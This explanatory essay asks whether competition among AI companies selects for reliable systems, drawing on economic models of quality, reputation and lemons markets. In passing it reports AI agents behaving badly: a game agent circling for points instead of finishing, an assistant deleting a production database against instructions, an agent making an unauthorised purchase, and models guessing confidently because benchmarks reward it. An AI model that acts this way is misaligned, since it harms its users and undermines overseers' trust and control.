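# Whether competition selects for reliable, error-free AI systems

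## What would it mean for competition to select for reliability?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers, investors and staff, and the largest release a new system every few months. People who study the industry disagree about how this competition affects quality. Some argue that customers leave systems that fail too often for ones that fail less, so competition should make AI more dependable over time. Others argue that the first or cheapest system wins, so companies sell systems before they have finished testing them. These systems write software and answer medical questions. Some are AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with tools such as a web browser or a company's database, often with nobody checking each step.

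*The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024), a widely used database that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, includes the pessimistic view under the category "competitive dynamics". Developers or states race to deploy AI for economic or strategic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, explains that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

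In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the repository's categories in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the two other top-rated risks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 if firms and governments carry on as they are, and about 7% if they take pragmatic precautions. These numbers are averages of opinion. The wording the experts received also included the claim that competition makes systems more error-prone, so they judged how much harm a race would do rather than whether that claim is true.

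Critics reply that buyers often pay for safety. Car makers advertise it, and parents will spend more on a baby product that they think is safer, so a firm that cuts corners gives its rivals a selling point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that people will stay in control of AI systems mainly because of market forces, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also want regulation to fill the gaps, and they list industries, from garment making to steamboats, that went through a race to the bottom, in which rivals each take more risk than they would jointly choose. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the critics more bluntly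 that "Corner-cutting is often competitive" and gives Volkswagen and Boeing as examples.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has voiced something of both views. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which the company's safety work made harder to bear. The two remarks are consistent if they concern different problems. A business notices when a model invents a figure in its accounts and will pay to avoid that, but it has much less reason to pay for research into harms that would fall on someone else. Much of the dispute depends on which errors each side has in mind, which the word "reliable" does not specify.

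### Reliability, accuracy, safety and alignment

In everyday speech a reliable thing is one that usually works. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactors ask for more than that, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed their practice and adapted it to AI agents. They arrive at four dimensions:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when it repeats the same task. A shop's agent that grants a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday fails here.
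- Robustness: small changes in conditions do not throw the system off. A customer who types "end my plan" should get the same result as one who types "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability: the system's stated confidence is a guide to when it will fail. Of the answers that it marks as 80% certain, about 80% should be right.
- Bounded severity: when the system does fail, the damage stays small. A list in the wrong order is a nuisance; a deleted customer database may close the business.

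Accuracy, the average share of tasks that a system gets right, is different from reliability. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks many times. The first always solves the same 50 and fails the other 50, while the second solves every task half the time, at random. Both have an accuracy of 50%. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate *p* on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. The first agent scores 1, the maximum, because its *p* is 0 or 1 on every task, and the second scores 0 because its *p* is always one half. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the 50 tasks it can do. With the second, somebody has to check every result, which may take as much work as doing the job by hand. The usual benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) report average success, so both agents would get the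 same score. In the team's own tests, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy.

The severity of failures also needs to be handled separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% has an excellent average. The team therefore leaves severity out of its overall reliability score and treats any increase in it as a breach of a hard limit.

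Rabanser and colleagues call their fourth dimension "safety" and say they use the word narrowly. More broadly, safety means the absence of serious harm when a system works or fails, including harm to people who neither made nor bought it. A program that writes persuasive fraud emails on request, without ever crashing or misunderstanding the request, is reliable but unsafe. Alignment is a third property, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it is meant to serve want. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle one spot indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never went for the finish line. An agent can pursue the wrong goal like this with perfect consistency. A market that strongly favored reliability could therefore still produce systems that consistently cause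 harm or do the wrong job.

### What selection needs

Selection happens when variants that do better under some pressure become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. It requires variation, success that depends on that variation, and retention, meaning that whatever succeeded carries over into the next round. Any of these can be missing in the AI market. If all the systems on sale fail equally often, buyers cannot choose a more reliable one. If buyers cannot see the failures, a less reliable system sells as well as a more reliable one. And if a company's next product does not inherit the reliability of the last, the gains are lost.

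Retention depends on what is being selected. Competition may select a model, the trained network at the core of an AI system. Kahn reports that Microsoft ran its office assistant Copilot only on OpenAI's models until it found that Anthropic's Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better, and then switched those tasks to Claude. Every copy of a model is identical, so retention within one generation is close to perfect. Retention is weaker between generations because developers train new models and, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge.

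Competition can also select among whole companies, as when one with a bad record runs out of customers or money and its habits disappear with it. Or it can select among design practices, such as having a model look up documents before it answers, which can spread by imitation while every firm survives. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, he argued that the way his company competes could start a "race to the top" on safety. One safety practice has spread. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a document on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Firms can copy such a document without taking the care that went into the original. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on whether the voluntary measures that developers have in common work over the long term.

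Competition selects *for* reliability only if products succeed because they are reliable, which is a stronger claim than that the winning products happen to be reliable. Kahn's article shows how hard this is to establish. A manager at the software company Salesforce told him that clients in finance and health care pressed for Claude because they thought it more secure, which looks like selection for something close to reliability. But Kahn attributes Claude's gains largely to better performance on tasks that businesses care about, especially coding. He adds that customers could become less willing to pay extra for a slight edge in accuracy as rival models catch up. If buyers choose a model for its accuracy and it only happens to be more reliable too, their choices don't consistently reward reliability.

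The pressure can come from markets, institutions or natural selection. In markets, buyers can switch and investors can withdraw. Institutions such as courts, regulators and insurers can penalise errors through damages, fines, lost licences or higher premiums. Natural selection doesn't require anyone to choose, because whatever leaves more copies becomes more common. It has shaped how often living things make errors in copying their genomes, and a similar process could in principle act on AI systems that spread by copying. It favours whatever persists, whether or not that is useful to anyone.

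### Who pays for an error, and when

For the market, the technical cause of an error counts for less than who bears the cost and how soon anyone notices.

| Who pays | The error shows at once | The error shows late |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | A coding agent deletes the company's live database | AI-written code contains a security hole that an attacker finds a year later |
| The maker | An agent buys something without the user's approval, and the maker refunds the money | Customers sue over a defect long after the release |
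| A third party | An image tool produces a sexual picture of someone who never agreed to it | An insurer's system wrongly refuses treatment, and the patient's health declines over months |

Two of these closely resemble documented incidents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase its user had not authorised. Competition should deal fastest with the deleted database, because the customer finds out within minutes, knows whose product did it, and can take the next contract elsewhere. It should do least for the patient, who did not choose the software and may never learn that it was involved. The rows can change, though. If a court orders the insurer or the software company to compensate the patient, the loss from the same error falls on a company that can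 do something about it.

External harm is the part of a failure's harm that falls on people other than the maker and the buyer. Bengio and colleagues use the example of the sexual picture. The person who asked for it got what he wanted, but the woman in it suffers psychological and social harm, which the tool's price doesn't reflect. Making the tool more reliable, in the sense that it does what the user asks every time, would make her position worse.

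Bengio and colleagues argue that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. When a loss is spread over a million people, none of them loses enough to hire a lawyer. A delayed harm arrives after the firm has collected the revenue and perhaps replaced the product. If nobody can trace the harm, victims do not know whom to blame. The contrast in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay between transport and social media depends on whether harm can be traced. After a crash, investigators can usually tie the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to their users.

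All this is economic reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues say only that market dynamics "may" open a gap between what firms do and what society needs. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel expects such a gap. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for addressing the risks, but only moderately to highly vulnerable to them. Some of those users are paying customers, so not all of this exposure is external harm.

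### Why no market pays for an error-free system

Even where the buyer bears the whole loss from every error, competition will not drive errors to zero. Engineers who run large internet services faced this limit long before the current AI boom. Google's *Embracing Risk* warns that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. The expense comes from duplicate equipment and from engineering work that would otherwise have gone into features customers can see.

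Meanwhile, each tenfold cut in the failure rate saves less than the one before. A company might run 10,000 tasks a month through an AI system and lose $100 on every failure. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 90 failures and saves $9,000 a month. The next tenfold cut saves $900, and the one after that saves $90. If the first cut costs $50 a month and each later one costs a hundred times more, the company buys the first but not the second, which would cost $5,000 to save $900. These figures are invented, and the hundredfold rule comes from web services. For AI, costs could rise more slowly or more steeply. In some uses, the next cut isn't available at any price. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of current methods ensures the reliability that critical domains require.

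Buyers may not notice the later steps. The book edition of the same chapter, O'Reilly's *Embracing Risk*, says that a person whose phone and network drop out now and then cannot tell a very good service from a nearly perfect one. Google Cloud's *Set realistic targets for reliability* advises aiming for something like 99.99% availability, never 100%, and treating the remainder as an "error budget" to use for new features. Aviation is about as strict as any industry, and its targets also allow for some errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

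The stopping point depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose each failure in the example also costs outsiders $900, bringing the total loss to $1,000. The second cut would then save $9,000 and cost $5,000, so it would be worthwhile for the company and outsiders taken together. But the company itself would still save only $900, so it stops at 0.1%.

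## When does a buyer pay for fewer errors?

Suppose buyers know how often each system fails. A buyer who gives a task to an AI system can then work out what to expect from it. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V*, a failure costs *L* and the seller charges *c* per task, the expected net value of the task is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

*L* includes the buyer's own losses, such as a payment nobody can recover or an afternoon spent restoring files, but not harm to anyone else.

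Suppose a buyer can choose between two systems for a task worth $5 when done correctly. System A succeeds 98% of the time and costs $1 per task, while system B succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.20. If each failure costs the buyer *L* dollars, A is worth $3.90 − 0.02*L* per task and B is worth $4.30 − 0.10*L*. The two are equal when *L* is $5. When a failure costs less than that, the buyer should choose B, although it fails five times as often. Drafting emails is one such task, since the writer can delete a bad draft and lose only a minute. But if the task is issuing refunds and a wrong refund costs $50, A nets $2.90 per task and B loses $0.70, so using B is worse than using no system. If a failure costs more than $195, A loses money too, and the buyer keeps the work for people until somebody sells a better system.

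More generally, a buyer will pay up to (*p*A − *p*B)(*V* + *L*) extra for the more reliable system. Each extra percentage point in the success rate is worth 1% of *V* + *L*, which is about five cents for the email and 55 cents for the refund.

### Checking the work instead

A buyer can also have a person review the output. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of either system's failures before they do damage, and throws the bad output away. Only a tenth of the failures then cost the buyer *L*, so A is worth 3.90 − 0.002*L* and B is worth 4.30 − 0.01*L*, less the same reviewing cost for both. The value of *L* above which A is the better choice rises from $5 to $50. If the reviewer can repair the failures they catch for $1 each, it rises to $86, because the buyer also recovers most of the value of B's failed attempts.

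With *L* at $20 and no review, A is worth $3.50 and B is worth $2.30. With review, B is worth $4.10 minus the cost of the review, so it beats unreviewed A whenever a review costs less than $0.60. That pays for 72 seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. A company that hopes to charge more for reliability is therefore competing with cheap reviewers as well as with other AI companies, and it does best where checking is slow.

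Long before AI, software developers used automatic tests and reviewed each other's changes. This probably helped coding assistants to spread while they still made frequent mistakes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, analysed usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of AI models. In late 2025, programming made up nearly half of the tokens (the fragments of text by which sellers meter usage). The share in the wider economy is surely lower, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately technology firms. Easy checking is also only one of several reasons why programmers might adopt AI early, and checking is still a burden. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey by Anthropic of over 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its output.

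An unattended agent has to be more reliable because nobody checks most of its steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides which steps of a job to give to AI. In the paper's example, a data scientist lets an AI system fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report, and then checks only the report. That check takes the same effort however many steps come before it, so adding a step to the chain saves human labour. But each added step also makes the whole chain more likely to fail, so the firm will add one only if the AI system is reliable enough at it.

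A test of the theory combined a database of occupational tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. AI did tend to handle runs of consecutive steps, and it handled a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to AI were far apart. A language model supplied the order of the steps, which weakens the test. The test also concerns how firms arrange work, not what they pay for reliability.

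### Long tasks and weak links

Small differences in reliability become large ones over many steps. If an agent needs 100 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. That improvement raises the success rate by 54 percentage points on the 100-step task and by 0.9 on a one-step task, so a buyer with the same *V* and *L* for both tasks would pay about 60 times as much for the improvement on the longer one.

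For long tasks, making an unreliable agent slightly more reliable is worth almost nothing to a buyer. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes a 100-step task, and at 95% it still completes fewer than one in a hundred. Demand for reliability can therefore stay flat as systems improve, then rise quickly once they are nearly good enough.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) modeled this kind of production well before AI agents. The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and each worker has a quality *q*, the share of the product's value that survives his work on average. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together, *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, so one very bad worker can waste everyone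 else's efforts.

Because the qualities multiply, good workers are worth most to firms that already have good workers. Suppose a $1,000 product requires ten tasks, each done by a different worker. If nine of the workers have a quality of 99%, raising the tenth from 90% to 99% adds about $82 in value. If the nine have a quality of 90%, the same change adds only about $35. In Kremer's model, the best firms therefore outbid the others for the best staff. If AI systems are like workers in this respect, firms that already make few mistakes will be the most willing to pay for a dependable system. Firms that make more mistakes gain less from it and may sensibly buy a cheaper one.

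In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply the same idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating the next one. The firm therefore can't assess each task separately.

Kremer also considers work done in stages, where someone can spot a spoiled item before others waste effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A late mistake destroys more finished work than an early one, so the most careful workers should come last. A company that runs several models in sequence has the same reason to use a cheap model for the early steps and a reliable one for the end, provided the company can catch the early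 mistakes.

Software is cheap to run again, so the analogy with workers fails when the buyer can retry. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so that two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for a good one. Suppose system B's failures are harmless and immediately obvious, as when a program fails its tests. Running B up to three times then succeeds 99.9% of the time and costs an average of 22 cents, which makes it more reliable and cheaper than A.

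Retries can even reverse the ranking of the consistent and erratic agents described earlier, which are both 50% accurate. With an automatic test for success, the erratic agent has a 99.9% chance of solving any given task within ten attempts, while the consistent agent still solves only half of the tasks. Buyers who have such a test should care less about consistency than buyers who don't.

When no test exists, a buyer can run a system several times and take the majority answer. With three runs of B, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Neither testing nor voting helps once an agent has sent money to the wrong person.

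Agents can also correct themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) discusses this when explaining why a company can't fully reproduce a rival's model by training on its answers. The imitator sees only the situations that the original gets into, so it has no guidance after its own mistakes, and its errors compound. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it acts and receives a score for the result, practises in the situations that its own mistakes create, so it can learn to recover from them. Multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates such an agent's chance of completing a task, since an error at step 40 need not ruin it. The O-ring argument remains strongest for actions that nobody can undo and for errors that neither the agent nor a test detects.

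### Which buyer the seller listens to

The seller decides which error rates buyers can choose from, and Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed why a monopolist may choose badly. When a seller offers one product at one price, the marginal buyer (the one closest to not buying) limits how much more the seller can charge for better quality. Other buyers may value the improvement much more, but the price doesn't reflect that.

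Suppose a hobbyist would pay $1 a month more for a system with half the errors, a law firm $6 more and a hospital's billing office $11 more. The improvement would cost the seller $4 per customer, so it should be made, because it is worth $18 to the three buyers and would cost $12 in total. But if the hobbyist is the marginal buyer and the seller wants to keep him, the seller can raise the price by only $1 and so leaves the errors in. Conversely, if the marginal buyer is the one who cares most about quality, the seller will provide more of it than the average buyer thinks is worth the cost.

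The natural solution is to sell more than one version. In Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), a seller designs varieties for different kinds of customer but offers everyone the same list of qualities and prices, and each customer chooses from it. AI companies do something similar. Taboga's examples are Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models and OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna.

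Rival sellers divide the market further. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which users who gain little from AI move to cheap open-source models, those who gain a lot stay with premium ones, and the premium seller cuts its prices for those in between. With two tiers, what the hospital can buy no longer depends on what the hobbyist will pay. But the tiers that Taboga describes differ in capability, speed and price, and a buyer who wants the same capability with a tenth of the failures may not find it for sale. People who are harmed by the cheap tier but didn't buy it have no influence on either tier.

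### What buyers of language models do

Data on AI purchases usually include prices and benchmark scores but not failure rates, so the evidence on demand for reliability is indirect. The most detailed study, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Three of the four researchers have posts at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

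Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Closed models still accounted for most usage on OpenRouter in 2025. The open models' share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Buyers were evidently paying for something that the benchmarks miss. It could be reliability, but the researchers also suggest brand reputation, privacy and customer support.

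That pattern did not last. By Taboga's estimates, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But usage of the four companies' closed models was still growing, and in July 2026 it was almost 40 times its level of January 2025. Token share also overstates cheap models' share of spending. A firm that spends the same amount on two models, one of them a tenth of the price, gets 91% of its tokens from the cheaper one. The figures fit a market in which cheap models took on a huge volume of new work while demand for expensive ones kept growing.

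Demand for quality also varied by use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues scored models on an index of several benchmarks, then averaged the scores of the models people used for each purpose. In late 2025, programming had the highest average, 0.51, and translation the lowest, 0.32. Programmers thus wanted strong models even though they could review the output, perhaps because finding and fixing a bug takes far longer than 72 seconds.

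Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. If prices rose with the harm a mistake could do, legal work should be near the top. The legal requests may have been bulk jobs such as sorting documents, or lawyers may have checked the results themselves. The data cover 30 days on one platform, so they aren't conclusive, but they give no sign that buyers in high-stakes professions automatically pay more.

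Buyers are more sensitive to price when they give up less by switching. When one of several companies hosting the same open-source model cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by about 11%. Customers who switch between these hosts get the same model, and OpenRouter's software makes some of these choices, partly based on price. *State of AI* (2026), a report based on OpenRouter's own data, compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But better models tend to cost more, so this comparison mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. The report attributes the popularity of some expensive models to a preference for quality and reliability, but the reliability part is a guess.

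Switching can be quick. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. But much of the switching is between models from the same company. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, it took usage almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and barely affected rival models. Taboga lists reasons for staying with a supplier, including saved conversations, tools connected to the buyer's systems, and tests tuned to one model's behavior.

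These costs can lead a buyer to keep the less reliable system. At a loss of $20 per failure, switching from B to A, both without review, gains the company $1.20 per task. If the switch costs $60,000 and the company runs 10,000 tasks a month, it needs five months to break even. The leading model on OpenRouter typically held its place for only a few months.

Buying from several suppliers makes comparison easier, but most firms do little of this. In the Azure data, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their usage on a single model, which suggests they were trying out the others. Individuals divide their use more widely. Among 170 active users in the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% used at least two chat assistants and 52.9% used three or more.

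A known flaw doesn't necessarily put buyers off. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Moonshot acknowledged that when instructions were ambiguous, K3 could be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. According to Taboga, so many people wanted it that within days the company had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions. It is unknown how many of them had read the warning.

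An experiment could measure demand for reliability directly by offering people AI plans with different error rates and prices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Respondents chose between hypothetical plans that differed in monthly price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored content in the answers. Their choices give a dollar value for privacy, but the plans did not differ in how often the assistant was wrong.

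## What happens when buyers cannot see the errors?

In the refund example, the buyer knew that system A fails 2% of the time and system B 10%. Real buyers seldom have such figures. The seller has usually tested the system and knows more, but has little reason to advertise the failures. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this gap in knowledge can destroy a market even when everyone in it behaves sensibly.

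### Why lemons drive out good cars

Akerlof's example is the used car. Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is good or a "lemon", which looks fine but keeps breaking down. After a year the owner has a fair idea, but a potential buyer still can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so most of the cars for sale are lemons. Buyers realise this and offer less, and then the owners of middling cars keep theirs too.

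This can go on until nobody trades. In a dollar version of Akerlof's calculation, owners value their used cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell. The average car would then be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so no buyer would pay $2,000. At $1,500, the owners of the best quarter keep their cars, the average value to owners falls to $750, and buyers will pay only $1,125. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3/2 × *p*/2 to buyers, which is three quarters of the price. No car is sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

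Trade would go ahead if both buyer and seller could see a system's quality, or if neither could. The second case is relevant to AI because developers can't always predict what a new model will do. When neither side can see the quality, buyers pay the same for good and bad systems, so nobody has a reason to make better ones.

The refund task shows how the lemons problem could affect AI. If a wrong refund costs $50, A is worth $3.90 per task to the buyer before subtracting the price, and B is worth minus $0.50. If buyers can't tell them apart and half the systems for sale are like A, they will pay up to the average, $1.70. That is enough for A's maker, who needs $1, but B's maker can charge the same price and needs only $0.20, so more companies will make systems like B. Once fewer than about a third of the systems are like A, buyers offer less than $1 and A's maker stops selling it. Only B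 is left, and buyers go back to having people issue the refunds.

AI sales have grown very quickly, so this extreme case doesn't describe the whole market. Many buyers can see the errors that matter to them, or lose little from the ones they miss. Akerlof's milder point applies more widely. When buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, most of the reward for making a good one goes to sellers as a group. A company whose agent never gets a refund wrong improves the reputation of all AI agents, including its rivals'.

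Markets also develop protections for buyers. Akerlof's examples include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller by not buying the brand again. He noticed that American restaurant chains cluster along highways between cities, where travellers don't know the local restaurants. Licences for doctors and lawyers also help assure buyers of quality, as audits and certificates might for AI. However, a guarantee covers only errors that the customer can find and prove.

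### Errors that show before use, after use or never

A shopper can check the color of a shirt before paying, but he has to eat a hamburger to judge it. Economists call the hamburger an experience good. With a credence good, the buyer may not be able to judge quality even after using it. For example, few drivers can tell whether a part their mechanic replaced needed replacing. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, modeled buyers who learn about quality only by using a product and sometimes misjudge it even then.

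AI outputs do not fall neatly into one class, because the same piece of work can contain errors of every kind.

| Output | The buyer can catch it before use | Use reveals it | The buyer may never know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program fails its tests | The program crashes when many customers log in at once | Thieves copy data through a security hole and leave no trace |
| Legal research | A case that the system cites doesn't exist | The other side's lawyer produces a ruling that the system missed | The system missed an argument that would have won, and so did everyone else |
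| Medical advice | The system suggests a drug that the patient's file lists as an allergy | The drug causes a rash | The patient recovers slowly, which might have happened anyway |

Programmers can easily catch many of the errors in the first column. A patient who asks for medical advice has to worry more about those in the last column, because illnesses get better or worse for many reasons, which makes bad advice hard to recognize. A company competing for customers on a limited testing budget will spend it on the failures that make them leave, so its product can seem steadily more dependable to customers while the hidden errors remain.

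Large buyers can detect errors more easily. A hospital that treats thousands of patients, for example, can compare recovery rates with and without an AI system and discover errors that no single patient could have detected. This comparison requires records, statisticians and a fair control group, which few small buyers have.

As systems become more reliable, buyers take longer to find out which is best. Even if buyers see every failure, A has a 36% chance of completing 50 tasks without one, so a clean record over 50 tasks doesn't prove much. It does rule out B, which would almost certainly have failed by then. But distinguishing a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails twice takes many thousands of tasks.

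### When a reputation is worth keeping

A seller who hopes for repeat business has a reason to keep quality up, even if no court would enforce a promise of quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough. They assumed that customers share information for free, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all in the next period. Even so, firms in their model cheat whenever competition pushes the price down to the cost of good quality, because they then earn no profit from honest sales and lose nothing when those sales disappear. Buyers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check in advance.

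Sellers therefore need a price above cost to stay honest. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) also found that high-quality goods must sell at a premium. The premium deters sellers from cutting quality for a quick profit before buyers notice, and it compensates them for building a reputation.

How large it has to be depends on how fast buyers notice. In a simplified version of Klein and Leffler's model, an honest firm earns a margin *m* in every period. A firm that cuts quality saves a further *s* per period, but after *n* periods buyers find out and it sells nothing more. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Honesty earns *m*/(1 − δ) in total and cheating earns (*m* + *s*)(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ), so the firm keeps its quality up if

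*m*δⁿ/(1 − δⁿ) ≥ *s*.

With *m* = 2 and δ = 0.9, a firm that buyers would catch after one period forgoes any saving up to 18. The limit falls to 3.8 if detection takes four periods, to 0.8 if it takes twelve, and to zero if buyers never discover the errors. Reputation therefore protects buyers well against a chatbot that keeps crashing, but hardly at all against the errors in the last column of the table.

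Klein and Leffler point out that real customers talk to each other less than their model assumes, forget, and are constantly joined by new customers who haven't heard the old complaints. All of this raises the price premium needed to keep a seller honest. A large firm needs a smaller premium, because a buyer's friends are more likely to have used its product. Word of mouth should therefore do more to discipline the maker of a famous chatbot than an obscure company that sells a billing agent.

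Customers must also know whose product failed. Someone who gets a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot will blame the airline and may not know which company trained the model. The airline can still put pressure on that company if it learns of the error.

Models have short lives, which weakens reputation further. Suppose a company fixes a model's quality at release, sells it for *T* periods, and then starts afresh with buyers who ignore its past. The largest saving it will resist is now *m*(δⁿ − δᵀ)/(1 − δⁿ). With a life of six periods and the same *m* and δ, that is 7.4 if buyers notice after one period and 0.7 if they notice after four. If they take six periods or longer, the company will have replaced the model by the time they notice.

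Buyers judge a new model partly by the company's earlier ones, though. Akerlof observed that companies often put an old brand name on a new product, and customers who moved from one Claude model to the next seem to have trusted the brand, or at least not minded staying with it. A company that plans to sell ten more models risks all of those sales when it releases one bad model. Brand loyalty is less useful to buyers if the new model behaves differently from the old one. Companies are also rewarded for quality only after a delay, and Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works only imperfectly for that reason. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower quality than they would if buyers could see it.

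Price competition shrinks profit margins, which can lower the quality that buyers want competition to deliver. Companies that host the same open-source model have thin margins because they quickly lose customers when they charge more than their rivals. A host can save money by compressing the model to run on fewer chips. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, but customers may not notice.

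A developer that trains its own models is in a different position, because it cannot recover the money spent on a finished training run. Klein and Leffler argue that the price has to exceed the costs that a firm could still avoid or recover, so every later sale above the running cost is worth protecting, even if the developer loses money overall. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) describes markets that can settle at a price that just covers average cost, including the fixed investment, but exceeds the cost of one more unit. No firm undercuts the others, because buyers know that poor quality would be more profitable at the lower price and would refuse to buy. Buyers of AI models have been less suspicious of low prices, judging by how much work they have given to cheap models.

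### Scores that reward guessing

Buyers who can't judge a model themselves may go by its benchmark scores, which gives companies a reason to train for those scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training for benchmark scores perpetuates hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. When they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

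Some of these errors appear before competition has any influence. In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a large amount of text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the data are mentioned exactly once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, so the survival of so many needs explaining.

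Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, the one that says "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. The one that guesses the rest and gets a quarter of them right scores 70, although it also gives its user 30 wrong answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

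The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The instructions would state a threshold *t*, and each wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the guessing model's score drops to 40 and it loses. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points.

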